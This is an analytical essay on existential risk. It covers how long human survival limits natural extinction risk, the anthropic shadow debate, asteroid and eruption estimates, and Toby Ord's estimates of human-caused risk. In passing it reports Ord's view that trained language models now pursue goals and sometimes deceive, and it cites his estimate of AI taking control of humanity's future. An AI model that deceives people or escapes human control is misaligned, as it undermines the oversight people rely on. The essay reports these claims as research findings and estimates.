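Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the lower of these rates as a baseline. The relative likelihood *L* of any other rate is the chance of surviving 200,000 years at that rate, divided by the chance at the baseline. Since the baseline chance is almost 1, *L* is practically equal to e^(−μt), and solving for the rate gives

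μ = −ln(L) / t.

For *L* = 0.1, −ln(*L*) is about 2.3. Dividing by 200,000 gives a rate of 0.0000115 a year, or about 1 in 87,000. For *L* = one in a million, −ln(*L*) is about 13.8 and the rate is about 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century, the extinction risk is about 0.1% at the first rate and 0.7% at the second.

A longer record of human survival puts a stricter limit on the risk of natural extinction. A 315,000-year-old fossil from Morocco may count as a modern human, although its age is approximate and its braincase looks more primitive. The genus *Homo*, which also includes Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, goes back about two million years.

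| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly limit at L = 0.1 | Per century | Yearly limit at L = one in a million | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| Modern humans, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.2% |
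| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

The limit in the last row depends on the extra assumption that modern humans face the same extinction rate as the genus as a whole. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, so it should outlast a typical species. The limits based on *Homo sapiens* alone are looser, but they are safer because they don't depend on this assumption.

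These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving 200,000 years if the annual risk of extinction were 1 in a million, and a 99.8% chance if it were 1 in 100 million, so our having survived that long is little evidence for one rate over the other.

*L* = 0.1 means that humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long at a rate of 1 in 87,000, not that there is a 10% chance the rate is that high. How probable the rate is also depends on what one believed beforehand, as the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Someone who thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a rate near zero equally plausible should now give the higher one about a 9% chance. Someone who started out 99% sure of the higher rate should still be about 91% sure of it. The stricter standard leaves much less room for disagreement,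 since even someone who started out 99% sure of a rate of 1 in 14,000 should now give it only about a 1-in-10,000 chance.

### Would survivors always find a safe past?

The main objection to the survival-time bound is that only survivors can examine the record, an observation selection effect that Manheim raised for pandemics. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that estimates based on observed frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy their observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left no one to observe them.

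Their main example, which Thomas reconstructs, concerns enormous volcanic eruptions. Each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each one. A period therefore has a 5% chance of containing an eruption that people survive, and a 50% chance of containing no eruption. Survivors will typically find eruptions in 5 out of 55 periods, or one in eleven, although the true chance is one in two. If they treat the observed frequency as the true chance, they will apparently underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

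*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) adds that humanity's existence may have required some catastrophes as well as the absence of others. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs had to be large enough to give mammals room to spread but small enough to leave some alive. On this view, even the impacts that geologists can see are a selected sample, because they had to be compatible with human evolution.

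Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the objection seriously and tested how much it could distort their limit. They assumed that after modern humans appeared, some further development had to occur before anyone could study the fossil record, such as the origin of language, writing or science. They then modelled the timing of that development in four ways:

- **Constant chance.** The development is equally likely to occur in any year, as if language had come from a single lucky mutation.
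- **Rising chance.** It becomes more likely over time, perhaps because populations grow.
- **Several steps.** A number of chance developments have to follow one another.
- **Fixed time.** It takes a set number of years, and chance plays no part.

With a constant chance, the bias is small. Even if science were so unlikely that it would normally take billions of years to appear, the limit at *L* = 0.1 would rise only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000, and the stricter limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The relative likelihood would then be (1 + μt)e^(−μt), and the extra factor of 1 + μt grows far too slowly to offset the exponential.

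A high extinction rate selects for species that develop science quickly. Suppose science takes a million years to appear on average and extinction typically strikes after 1,000 years. Almost every such species dies out before it can study its history. The rare exceptions must have developed science unusually fast, so their past would be only about 1,000 years long. A record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. The rising-chance and several-step models give similar results unless they make early science almost impossible.

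The bound fails under the fixed-time model, which assumes that no species develops science faster than another. If science always takes 195,000 years, every species that can study its past has survived at least that long, so only humanity's last 5,000 years of survival are evidence about the risk. The limits then rise to about 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 360 a year. If science takes exactly 200,000 years, the model sets no limit.

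Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. To defend an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, one must accept that humanity had only about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving this long. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, but e^(−20) is about 1 in 500 million.) Anyone who accepts that much luck should also consider that science could have developed quickly by luck, which the fixed-time model rules out. The rising-chance and several-step models can also be tuned to allow extinction rates above the bound, but only by giving science less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within the first 10,000 years.

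Archaeology offers some support for this reply. Modern behaviour, such as symbolic art and finely made blades, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of art and advanced tools in Africa date from as early as 164,000 years ago. Some groups were therefore more than 100,000 years ahead of others. This evidence is only indirect, because people made art long before they could date fossils, and later steps such as farming may have been harder to speed up.

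### Is there any shadow to correct for?

Thomas argues that the correction was unnecessary. The survivors in the volcano example know both how often eruptions occurred and that none of them was fatal. The factor of 5.5 comes from looking only at the number of eruptions and treating survival as given, even though survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

Suppose there was one eruption in eleven periods and humanity survived. Among histories in which people survive, this record is about 4 times as likely if the true chance of an eruption in each period is one in two as it is if the chance is one in eleven. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven. Together, the two effects favour one in eleven by a factor of about 72, exactly as the record would if eruptions were harmless, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true chance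 in this example.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the survival-time bound. The full evidence is that humanity has survived for 200,000 years and that science appeared during that time. The probability of this evidence is the chance of surviving that long multiplied by the chance that science appears in that time, given survival. The second factor is the same for every extinction rate, so it cancels out when rates are compared. This holds for all four models, including the fixed-time one, and the limits go back to 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000.

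Humans seem entitled to treat their own survival as evidence about natural risks, even though they could not have observed anything else. Thomas asks the reader to imagine a Martian who has followed human history from a safe distance. The Martian could have watched humanity die out, so everyone agrees that humanity's survival is evidence for the Martian about the risk. Humans who have read the same history know the same facts, except that they also know they are the humans in it, and it is hard to see how that could be relevant to how often eruptions happen.

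Thomas relies on the contested principle that people should match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. This conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own existence. Ćirković and colleagues would also reject the Martian comparison if they think that being a survivor changes what the evidence means. Even so, for human extinction, no correction is needed if Thomas is right, and a plausible correction less than doubles the limit if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right. Only someone who both accepts the shadow and believes in a nearly fixed timetable for science has to give up the limit.

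The anthropic shadow still has defenders. *A pin and a balloon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that lucky survivors may be unusually fragile, like an old car that still runs but would fall apart if its owner tried a stunt in it. If a car had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting the 300,000 miles it has driven, its chance of survival halved about ten times, or once every 30,000 miles. If the chance was 1 in a million, it halved about twenty times, or once every 15,000 miles. A thousandfold difference in luck therefore only halves the distance the car can expect to go. A reader objected that fragility depends on the kind of luck, since a tank that came through a dozen battles because every shell missed is as sturdy as a new one. The tank is the better comparison for asteroids, because a near miss does not weaken the Earth.

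### Other species and known hazards

Another way to check for bias is to use evidence that human survival could not have distorted. Other mammals did not have to live long for people to exist, so their fossils are a fairer sample. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that a typical species' chance of extinction each year is between 1 in 560,000 and 1 in 43 million. The lowest estimate comes from family trees built from DNA, a method that some researchers criticise. For primates, the same kind of method gives estimates between 1 in 2.8 million and 1 in 4.6 million.

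All of these rates are well below the limits based on *Homo sapiens* alone. The highest is slightly above the 1-in-870,000 limit for the genus, which is another reason to treat that limit with caution. People are in some ways safer than a typical mammal because they live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are very numerous. But large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher extinction risk.

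Extinct human relatives are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Across hominins, the wider group of human relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, a species has a 50% chance of lasting ln(2)/μ years, so these medians correspond to yearly rates of about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Modern humans may have driven some of these species extinct by displacing them, in which case the purely natural rate was lower.

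The table compares the known hazards with the limit, using frequencies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. A flood basalt is a vast outpouring of lava that can continue for many thousands of years. Gamma-ray bursts and supernovae are stellar explosions that could damage life on Earth if close enough. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it reached.

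| Event | About one every | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | 0.6% |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 0.002% |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 0.0003% |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 0.0001% |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 0.00006% |
| Vacuum collapse | more than 1 billion years | less than 0.00001% |

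Humanity could probably survive the events in the first two rows. Even if all the other events were certain to kill everyone, their combined risk would be about 1 in 4.7 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of the 1-in-87,000 limit. Mass extinctions are also rare. Geologists recognise 18 in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years, and only five of those were major.

Vacuum collapse leaves no survivors and no traces, so its frequency is the hardest to estimate. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) sought a method unaffected by the anthropic shadow. They reasoned that if such events were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95% confidence that such events occur less than once in 2.5 billion years on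 average. Thomas thinks that this method also discards evidence, and that our survival alone supports a stricter limit of 4.5 billion years.

### How astronomers lowered the asteroid risk

In 1998, the United States Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across. Astronomers then knew of only about 200, or about 20% of the total, according to Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) reports that 873 had been found and estimates that about 50 were left, so the search was about 95% complete.

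*NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the near-Earth asteroid population, uses an average chance of 0.0015 per million years that a given object hits Earth. For about 920 large asteroids, that means roughly one impact every 700,000 years. But an asteroid no longer adds to this century's risk once astronomers know its orbit well enough to rule out a collision this century. If they have done so for every large asteroid they know of, only the 50 undiscovered ones still pose a risk, and the chance of an impact this century is about 1 in 130,000. In 1998, when over 700 were undiscovered, it would have been about 1 in 9,000.

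As with asteroid 2024 YR4, only the estimate of the risk fell. The lower estimate also holds only for a limited time, because orbits become harder to predict further ahead. Over millions of years, a known asteroid is as likely to hit Earth as an unknown one. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (2023) extends the search to the next thousand years and singles out a few large asteroids for closer study. People might be able to deflect an asteroid on a collision course, but nobody can prevent a super-eruption.

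The calculation assumes that undiscovered asteroids resemble the known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) supports this, finding that undiscovered objects probably follow similar orbits unless the surveys have always had a bias that no one has noticed. The calculation also leaves out comets, many of which come from the outer solar system and arrive with little warning.

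Astronomers have made much less progress with smaller asteroids. They have found over 42,000 near-Earth asteroids, but these include only about 40% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre across and 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, 2026, *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*). *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) estimates that a five-year survey by NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope would raise the catalogued share of asteroids over 140 metres from 38% to about 76%.

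Asteroids of at least 140 metres hit Earth about once in 11,000 years, according to the 2025 study of impact probability. The estimate is rough because only three of the five million simulated objects struck the planet, so one impact more or fewer would have changed the estimated rate by a third. This rate is higher than even the loosest limit on extinction risk inferred from how long humanity has survived. The two figures are consistent because an asteroid of this size would devastate a region but leave most of humanity alive.

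### How geologists raised the eruption risk

By contrast, the estimated frequency of super-eruptions, which expel at least a trillion tonnes of material, has risen. In 2004, researchers estimated that one occurs every 45,000 to 714,000 years. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) shortened the estimated interval to about 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

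The estimate rose because the data and method changed, not because volcanoes had become more active. The 2004 estimate used 42 eruptions from the past 36 million years, but erosion and later deposits hide much of the evidence over such a long period. Rougier and colleagues started from 1,379 eruptions in the past 100,000 years and, for each size, kept only the period in which the record seemed complete. For all but the largest eruptions, that was mostly the last 2,000 years. They then fitted a smooth curve to the frequencies of eruptions of different sizes, which let them use the many smaller eruptions to help estimate how often the few largest ones occur.

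This makes better use of the data, but the result depends on the curve. In the size range around super-eruptions, the record contains only four eruptions in 100,000 years, while the curve implies about three times as many. Rougier and colleagues think geologists probably haven't identified the others yet. But if super-eruptions have different causes from smaller eruptions, the smaller ones are a poor guide to how often super-eruptions happen, and the estimated 17,000 years between them may be too short.

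Ice cores provide a partial check, because large eruptions leave layers of sulphate in polar ice. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted these layers in a core from Antarctica and found a nearly constant rate of eruptions, which supports an assumption that Rougier and colleagues had to make. The core contains 75 layers from eruptions of about magnitude 7 or above, one step below a super-eruption on a scale where each step means ten times as much material. This works out to one every 2,700 years, while the 2018 curve gives one every 1,200. The gap suggests that the 2018 estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, but it is not decisive, because the core may lack layers from some eruptions in the far north and the sulphate in a layer is only loosely related to an eruption's size.

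The new figure is still used, though not always consistently. A 2025 press release from the University of St Andrews gives a return period of about 17,000 years for super-eruptions, but also a chance as low as 0.12% in the next 100 years. A return period of 17,000 years implies a chance of about 0.6% per century, and a 0.12% chance implies one super-eruption about every 83,000 years.

On current estimates, a super-eruption this century is several hundred times as likely as the impact of a kilometre-sized asteroid. No equivalent of the sky survey could rule out eruptions at most volcanoes for the next hundred years. But the higher frequency is little guide to the risk of extinction. If super-eruptions occur every 17,000 years, modern humans have lived through about a dozen. By the *L* = 0.1 standard, that record rules out a chance of more than about 20% that a given one ends humanity. If they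 occur every 48,000 years, humans have lived through only about four, and the limit is a much weaker 55%.

The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago is the best test of whether a volcano could end humanity, because it was the largest eruption of the past two million years. It does not seem to have come close to killing everyone, though some researchers believe it reduced humanity to a small remnant. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes also show no sign of a population crash, with the possible exception of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. The eruption may still have killed a great many people, because the climate records average over decades and could miss a few terrible years.

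### Natural hazards in a modern world

The survival-time bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. If the rate has varied, the formula limits its average over the whole period, and a recent increase would barely change that average. Suppose natural extinction risk was negligible until 1926 and then jumped to 1 in 1,000 a year. Humanity would have had about a 90% chance of surviving the century since, so its survival would be almost no evidence against the jump.

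Air travel may have caused such a jump for disease, and modern conditions could have done the same for other natural hazards. A small asteroid could set off a war if a government mistook the explosion for a nuclear attack. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was about 20 metres across, but it released nearly 500 kilotons of energy and injured more than 1,500 people. It came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can hardly see. A super-eruption may also be more dangerous to societies that depend on a few staple harvests than it was to small bands of foragers, although food stores and trade reduce that danger.

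Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that the bound is still informative in such cases. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. The old annual risk from all natural causes was at most 1 in 14,000 by their most cautious limit and 1 in 870,000 by their most optimistic one. For the claim to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the cautious limit, or 870 under the optimistic one. At least 93% of the claimed risk would then come from conditions that people created, even though nobody set off the disease.

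This shows where such a risk would come from, but it does not limit how large the risk could be. The factors of 14 and 870 are minimums, and a large factor is not absurd. Before ocean travel, no disease could reach people on every continent, so the original chance of extinction by disease may have been close to zero. Even a small risk today would then be larger by an enormous factor. Whether a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is credible depends on what is known about pathogens, because the age of the species cannot settle the question.

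The bound also does not depend on the recent decline in deaths from famines, epidemics and natural disasters. Humanity survived nearly all of the 200,000-year record without vaccines, granaries or storm warnings, and the years since 1900 lengthen that record by only about 0.06%. The bound would be the same if floods and infections still killed people at the rates of 1900, because it rests on natural extinction risk having been low all along.

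## Does low natural risk show that human-caused risk is higher?

Humanity's long survival puts a low limit on natural extinction risk, and many writers then take a further step. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have lived with asteroids, eruptions and diseases for at least 200,000 years, so the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes must be low.
2. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and with engineered pathogens and advanced AI for less, so no comparable record limits human-caused risk.
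3. Human-caused risk is therefore probably greater than natural risk.

Both premises are well supported, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because a risk may be tiny even if no record rules it out. The argument needs another premise about how dangerous weapons and technologies are.

### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of the survival-time bound, made the argument in a Cambridge lecture, *Will we cause our own extinction?* (Ord 2015). He put the risk of natural extinction below 1% a century, and probably below 0.1%. He thought it very difficult to set an upper or lower limit on human-caused risk, but argued that it was currently at least ten times the natural risk. Because he gave only an upper limit for natural risk, human-caused risk could be ten times as high and still be very small.

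In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his best guess at the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Existential catastrophes include permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction.

| Danger | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Super-eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
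| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose aims conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Ord puts total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from super-eruptions. He leaves out natural pandemics because the survival argument does not clearly cover diseases in an age of air travel. Including them would double natural risk, but it would still be only about 0.1% of total risk.

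About 98% of the summed risk comes from AI, engineered pandemics and the two miscellaneous categories, the dangers with the shortest records. Nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage together carry a risk of about 0.3%, still about thirty times Ord's total for natural risks.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes those in *The Precipice* as the most comprehensive set available at the time, but doubts that anyone can know even the order of magnitude for some of these dangers. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris in the podcast interview *#72* (2020) that he did not expect readers to feel compelled to accept the numbers. He also explained that his one-in-six estimate assumes people will respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If they mostly carry on as they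 are, his estimate is one in three.

Four years later, Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, gave no new numbers because none had moved far, but he described which way each risk had gone:

- **Climate change: down.** Emissions were heading well below the worst official scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Lower emissions reduced the danger itself, while the narrower range reduced only the estimate, as with asteroid 2024 YR4.
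- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.
- **Pandemics: mixed.** Researchers had developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.
- **AI: mixed.** Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and did not inherently pursue goals, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

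The reassuring part of the AI assessment has since weakened. In another podcast interview, *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), Ord says that further training has led language models to pursue goals and sometimes to deceive.

### What 81 years can rule out

The formula that sets an upper limit on estimates of natural extinction risk can also be applied to the nuclear age. With *t* = 81 years and a relative likelihood of 0.1, the limit is 2.3/81, or about 2.8% a year. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of going extinct within a century, so our survival so far rules out only the most pessimistic estimates.

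| Constant extinction risk | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million a year | 99.99% |
| 1 in 6 a century | 86% |
| 1 in 3 a century | 72% |
| 2.8% a year | 10% |

Someone who in 1945 thought the first two rates equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 54%. Eighty-one years of survival are only weak evidence for a negligible risk over an alarming one. Ord similarly considers survival over the two centuries since the Industrial Revolution compatible with a risk of 50% a century.

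A short record can by itself make human-caused risk look high. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) illustrates this with a rule that estimates the yearly chance of a failure that has never happened as one divided by three times the number of years without it. The rule gives about 1 in 600,000 a year for natural extinction, based on 200,000 years, and about 0.4% a year for nuclear weapons, based on the 77 years up to when Baum wrote. The second figure is about 2,600 times the first only because the record is 2,600 times shorter. The rule would also give ballpoint pens, which went on sale in New York in 1945, about the same chance of ending humanity as nuclear weapons, because it doesn't take into account how dangerous something is.

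The conclusion we can draw from the two survival records depends on our earlier beliefs. Suppose someone starts out knowing nothing about either natural or human-caused risk. For each, they think the annual chance of extinction is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10. After updating on 200,000 years of surviving natural risk and 81 years of surviving human-caused risk, they should be about 74% confident that human-caused risk is greater. Averaging over the possible rates, they should put the chance of human-caused extinction in the next century at about 5%, roughly 800 times the chance of natural extinction.

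These results are dramatic given that they use no evidence about weapons, and they come largely from the starting assumption. If the range begins at 1 in a quadrillion instead, the confidence falls to 63% and the risk over the next century to just under 3%. The lengths of the records somewhat support the claim that human-caused risk is probably greater than natural risk, but they cannot show that it is high.

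Ord agrees, and told Wiblin and colleagues that the argument "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". He thinks long survival is a reason to lower one's initial estimate of the danger from asteroids, but that there is no similar reason to lower the estimate for new technologies. The argument doesn't settle whether the initial estimate was reasonable.

### What the nuclear near misses show

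Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that assessing human-caused risk "relies far more on speculation". Their main piece of evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy thought the chance of a nuclear war was between a third and a half. If the chance was one in three, and 0.1% of nuclear wars lead to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was

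1/3 × 0.001 = 1 in 3,000.

This is more than four times the most cautious limit on natural risk (1 in 14,000 a year) and 290 times the most optimistic one (1 in 870,000 a year).

The comparison is between the worst year of the nuclear age and an average over 200,000 years. If the crisis was the only danger since 1945, the average risk was about 1 in 243,000 a year, well below the cautious limit. Reaching that limit would have taken about 17 such crises, and the chance of getting through them all without a nuclear war is about 0.1%. On these assumptions, average nuclear risk has almost certainly been lower than the most cautious natural limit. It may still have been higher than natural risk itself, which could be far below any of the limits. The 1-in-243,000 figure is about four times Ord's best guess for the risk from all natural causes.

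Kennedy's estimate is also hard to assess because, although he knew more about the crisis than almost anyone, nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars. Other incidents show that the danger did not depend only on his decisions. The Spectator's *How close is humanity to destroying itself?* retells a story from *The Precipice* about an American captain on Okinawa who received orders to launch nuclear missiles during the crisis. He refused because the alert level had not been raised first, and sent two men to shoot a lieutenant at another site if the lieutenant tried to launch without confirmation. The story rests on the account of an airman who says he was there.

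In a better-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, according to Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*. Such incidents show how a war could start by accident, but each time somebody or something stopped it. If ten of them had each carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one would have been less than 2%. Survivorship bias does not explain the absence of nuclear war, because such a war would probably have left many people alive to record it.

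The 0.1% chance of extinction is an assumption with no data behind it. Ord's own estimate of 1 in 1,000 multiplies a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century by a 2% chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's potential. He therefore considers war much less likely than a repeat of 1962 every few decades would imply, but far more likely to have permanent effects.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite a rough estimate from 2009 of a 1% chance that climate change will warm the world by 20°C, which would make most of it uninhabitable. That estimate now looks much too high. Scientists are 95% confident that doubling carbon dioxide causes less than 5°C of warming. Even at 5°C per doubling, 20°C would take about four doublings, or sixteen times the pre-industrial concentration. Extreme warming remains possible, because some models include feedbacks that would add several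 degrees at high concentrations, but this possibility is weaker evidence for high human-caused risk than it was in 2019.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

With today's arsenals, there is no known way for a nuclear war to kill everyone, as Ord himself said in 2024. The main danger to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people this way. Another research team expects much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. Even under the higher estimate, up to three billion people would survive. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely to be major targets, and people there could fish for food.

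Ord replies that scientists did not describe nuclear winter until 38 years after the first atomic bomb, so they may have missed other effects. Countries could also build far larger arsenals. An appeal to unknown effects could make any technology look dangerous, but it has some force here because researchers overlooked the most important known effect for decades.

The estimates differ most for biological risks. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged extinction from an engineered pathogen alone to be extremely unlikely, while Ord gives 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe. Part of the gap comes from what each estimate covers, and the rest from how much weight Ord gives to intention. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and they kill their hosts only if doing so helps them spread or barely hinders it. A person designing a weapon could aim to kill as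 many people as possible.

Few people want to kill everyone, but as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use, more of them may become able to try. Suppose one person in ten million has this aim. If 1,000 people have the necessary skills, the chance that at least one of them has the aim is about 1 in 10,000. If ten million people have the skills, the chance is 63%. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own members. It carried out nerve gas attacks but failed to make an anthrax weapon. The case supports both Ord's worry about motives and the sceptics' point that causing a catastrophe is much harder than wanting one.

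The difficulty of killing everyone is a weaker objection to estimates that include permanent collapse, but including collapse also weakens the limit on natural risk. Baum points out that civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, so the survival of earlier foragers is little evidence of whether it could withstand a great eruption. Applied to 10,000 years, the survival formula allows a natural risk of collapse of up to 2.3% a century. Ord reaches a similar figure of 2% from the 50 centuries since the first cities. A fair comparison must therefore use the same outcome, either extinction or collapse, for both natural and human-caused risks. Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural existential risk depends on a further judgement that civilisation would usually recover.

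That judgement is very uncertain. Ord notes that civilisation arose independently at least five times, which suggests that survivors could rebuild it, but there has been only one industrial revolution. He has found that people's estimates of the chance of recovery range from about 10% to 99.9%.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised high estimates of existential risk in a series of posts on climate change, AI and biology. In one of them, *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), Thorstad addresses Ord's case for a 1 in 30 risk, including the argument that cheap biotechnology enlarges the pool of potential attackers. Thorstad has also argued that experts widely consider existential risk from biology to be low this century. A critic replied that Thorstad had cited only a few groups of researchers, too few to establish what most experts think.

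Thorstad's broader complaint is about the standard of evidence. In the interview *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk*, he discusses the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and a tendency he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Ord's table fits that description, since its estimates are lowest for the best-understood dangers and highest for the least-understood ones. Estimates of asteroid risk fell when astronomers looked more closely, and estimates of climate risk have fallen too, so a sceptic can reasonably expect some of the other estimates to fall.

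Defenders of high estimates reply that confidence in safety also needs evidence. Ord reached his 10% estimate of the risk from AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people build AI more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Wiblin argued that 95% confidence in the safety of such a system is a strong claim about something that does not yet exist. Koehler answered that a 5 or 20% chance of everyone dying, or of things going extremely badly, also sounds like a strong claim.

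Both are right, so deciding who bears the burden of proof cannot settle the argument. Ord concedes that a figure of 2% for AI would not be very different from his own, because the evidence is so uncertain that an estimate could easily change by a factor of five. But 2% would still be 200 times his estimate for all natural causes. To reverse the comparison, a sceptic would have to show that human-caused risk as a whole is about 1,700 times lower than Ord thinks, which is much harder than showing that he exaggerates.

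### Technology on both sides

Natural and human-caused risk are linked, because much of the technology that protects people from natural risk adds to human-caused risk. Knowing how a virus infects cells helps researchers design a vaccine, but it could also help someone make the virus worse. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins. An AI system has since predicted the structures of 200 million, which speeds up all kinds of biological research. Industry made households rich enough to survive droughts and storms, but its emissions are also warming the climate.

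Spaceflight could also either reduce or increase risk. A spacecraft that could push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it, and Baum lists this among the ways people could affect a supposedly natural risk. The benefit is also limited, because none of the proposed methods would work on an asteroid 10 km across, which would have about a thousand times the mass of a 1 km one. Monitoring human-caused dangers can also reveal natural ones. American satellites built to detect Soviet nuclear tests discovered gamma-ray bursts, one of the natural hazards in the survival literature.

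A forecaster who sees deaths from disease fall because biology has advanced has some reason to think that people have also become more capable of causing a pandemic. But the two don't always go together, because some protective technologies are of very little use to attackers. Ord's examples are cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light and sequencing that can identify any pathogen in a sample, all of which would help against both natural and engineered diseases.

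Modern technology helped cause both the recent fall in ordinary deaths and new human-caused dangers. But the upper bound on natural risk comes from humanity's 200,000-year survival record, which does not depend on modern technology. That record therefore gives no reason to infer that human-caused risk is high.

### A dangerous century or a dangerous future

Human-caused risk could be high now without staying high. Ord thinks the present period of danger can last only a handful of centuries, because either people will bring the risk down or a catastrophe will end the period. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about an even chance of lasting four centuries and a 16% chance of lasting ten.

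Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk stays at one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six. The gain would also be exactly one century if the constant risk were 1 in 100, because making this century safe doesn't reduce the risk in later ones. But if the risk is one in six this century and 1 in 10,000 in each century afterwards, removing this century's risk would add about 1,700 centuries on average.

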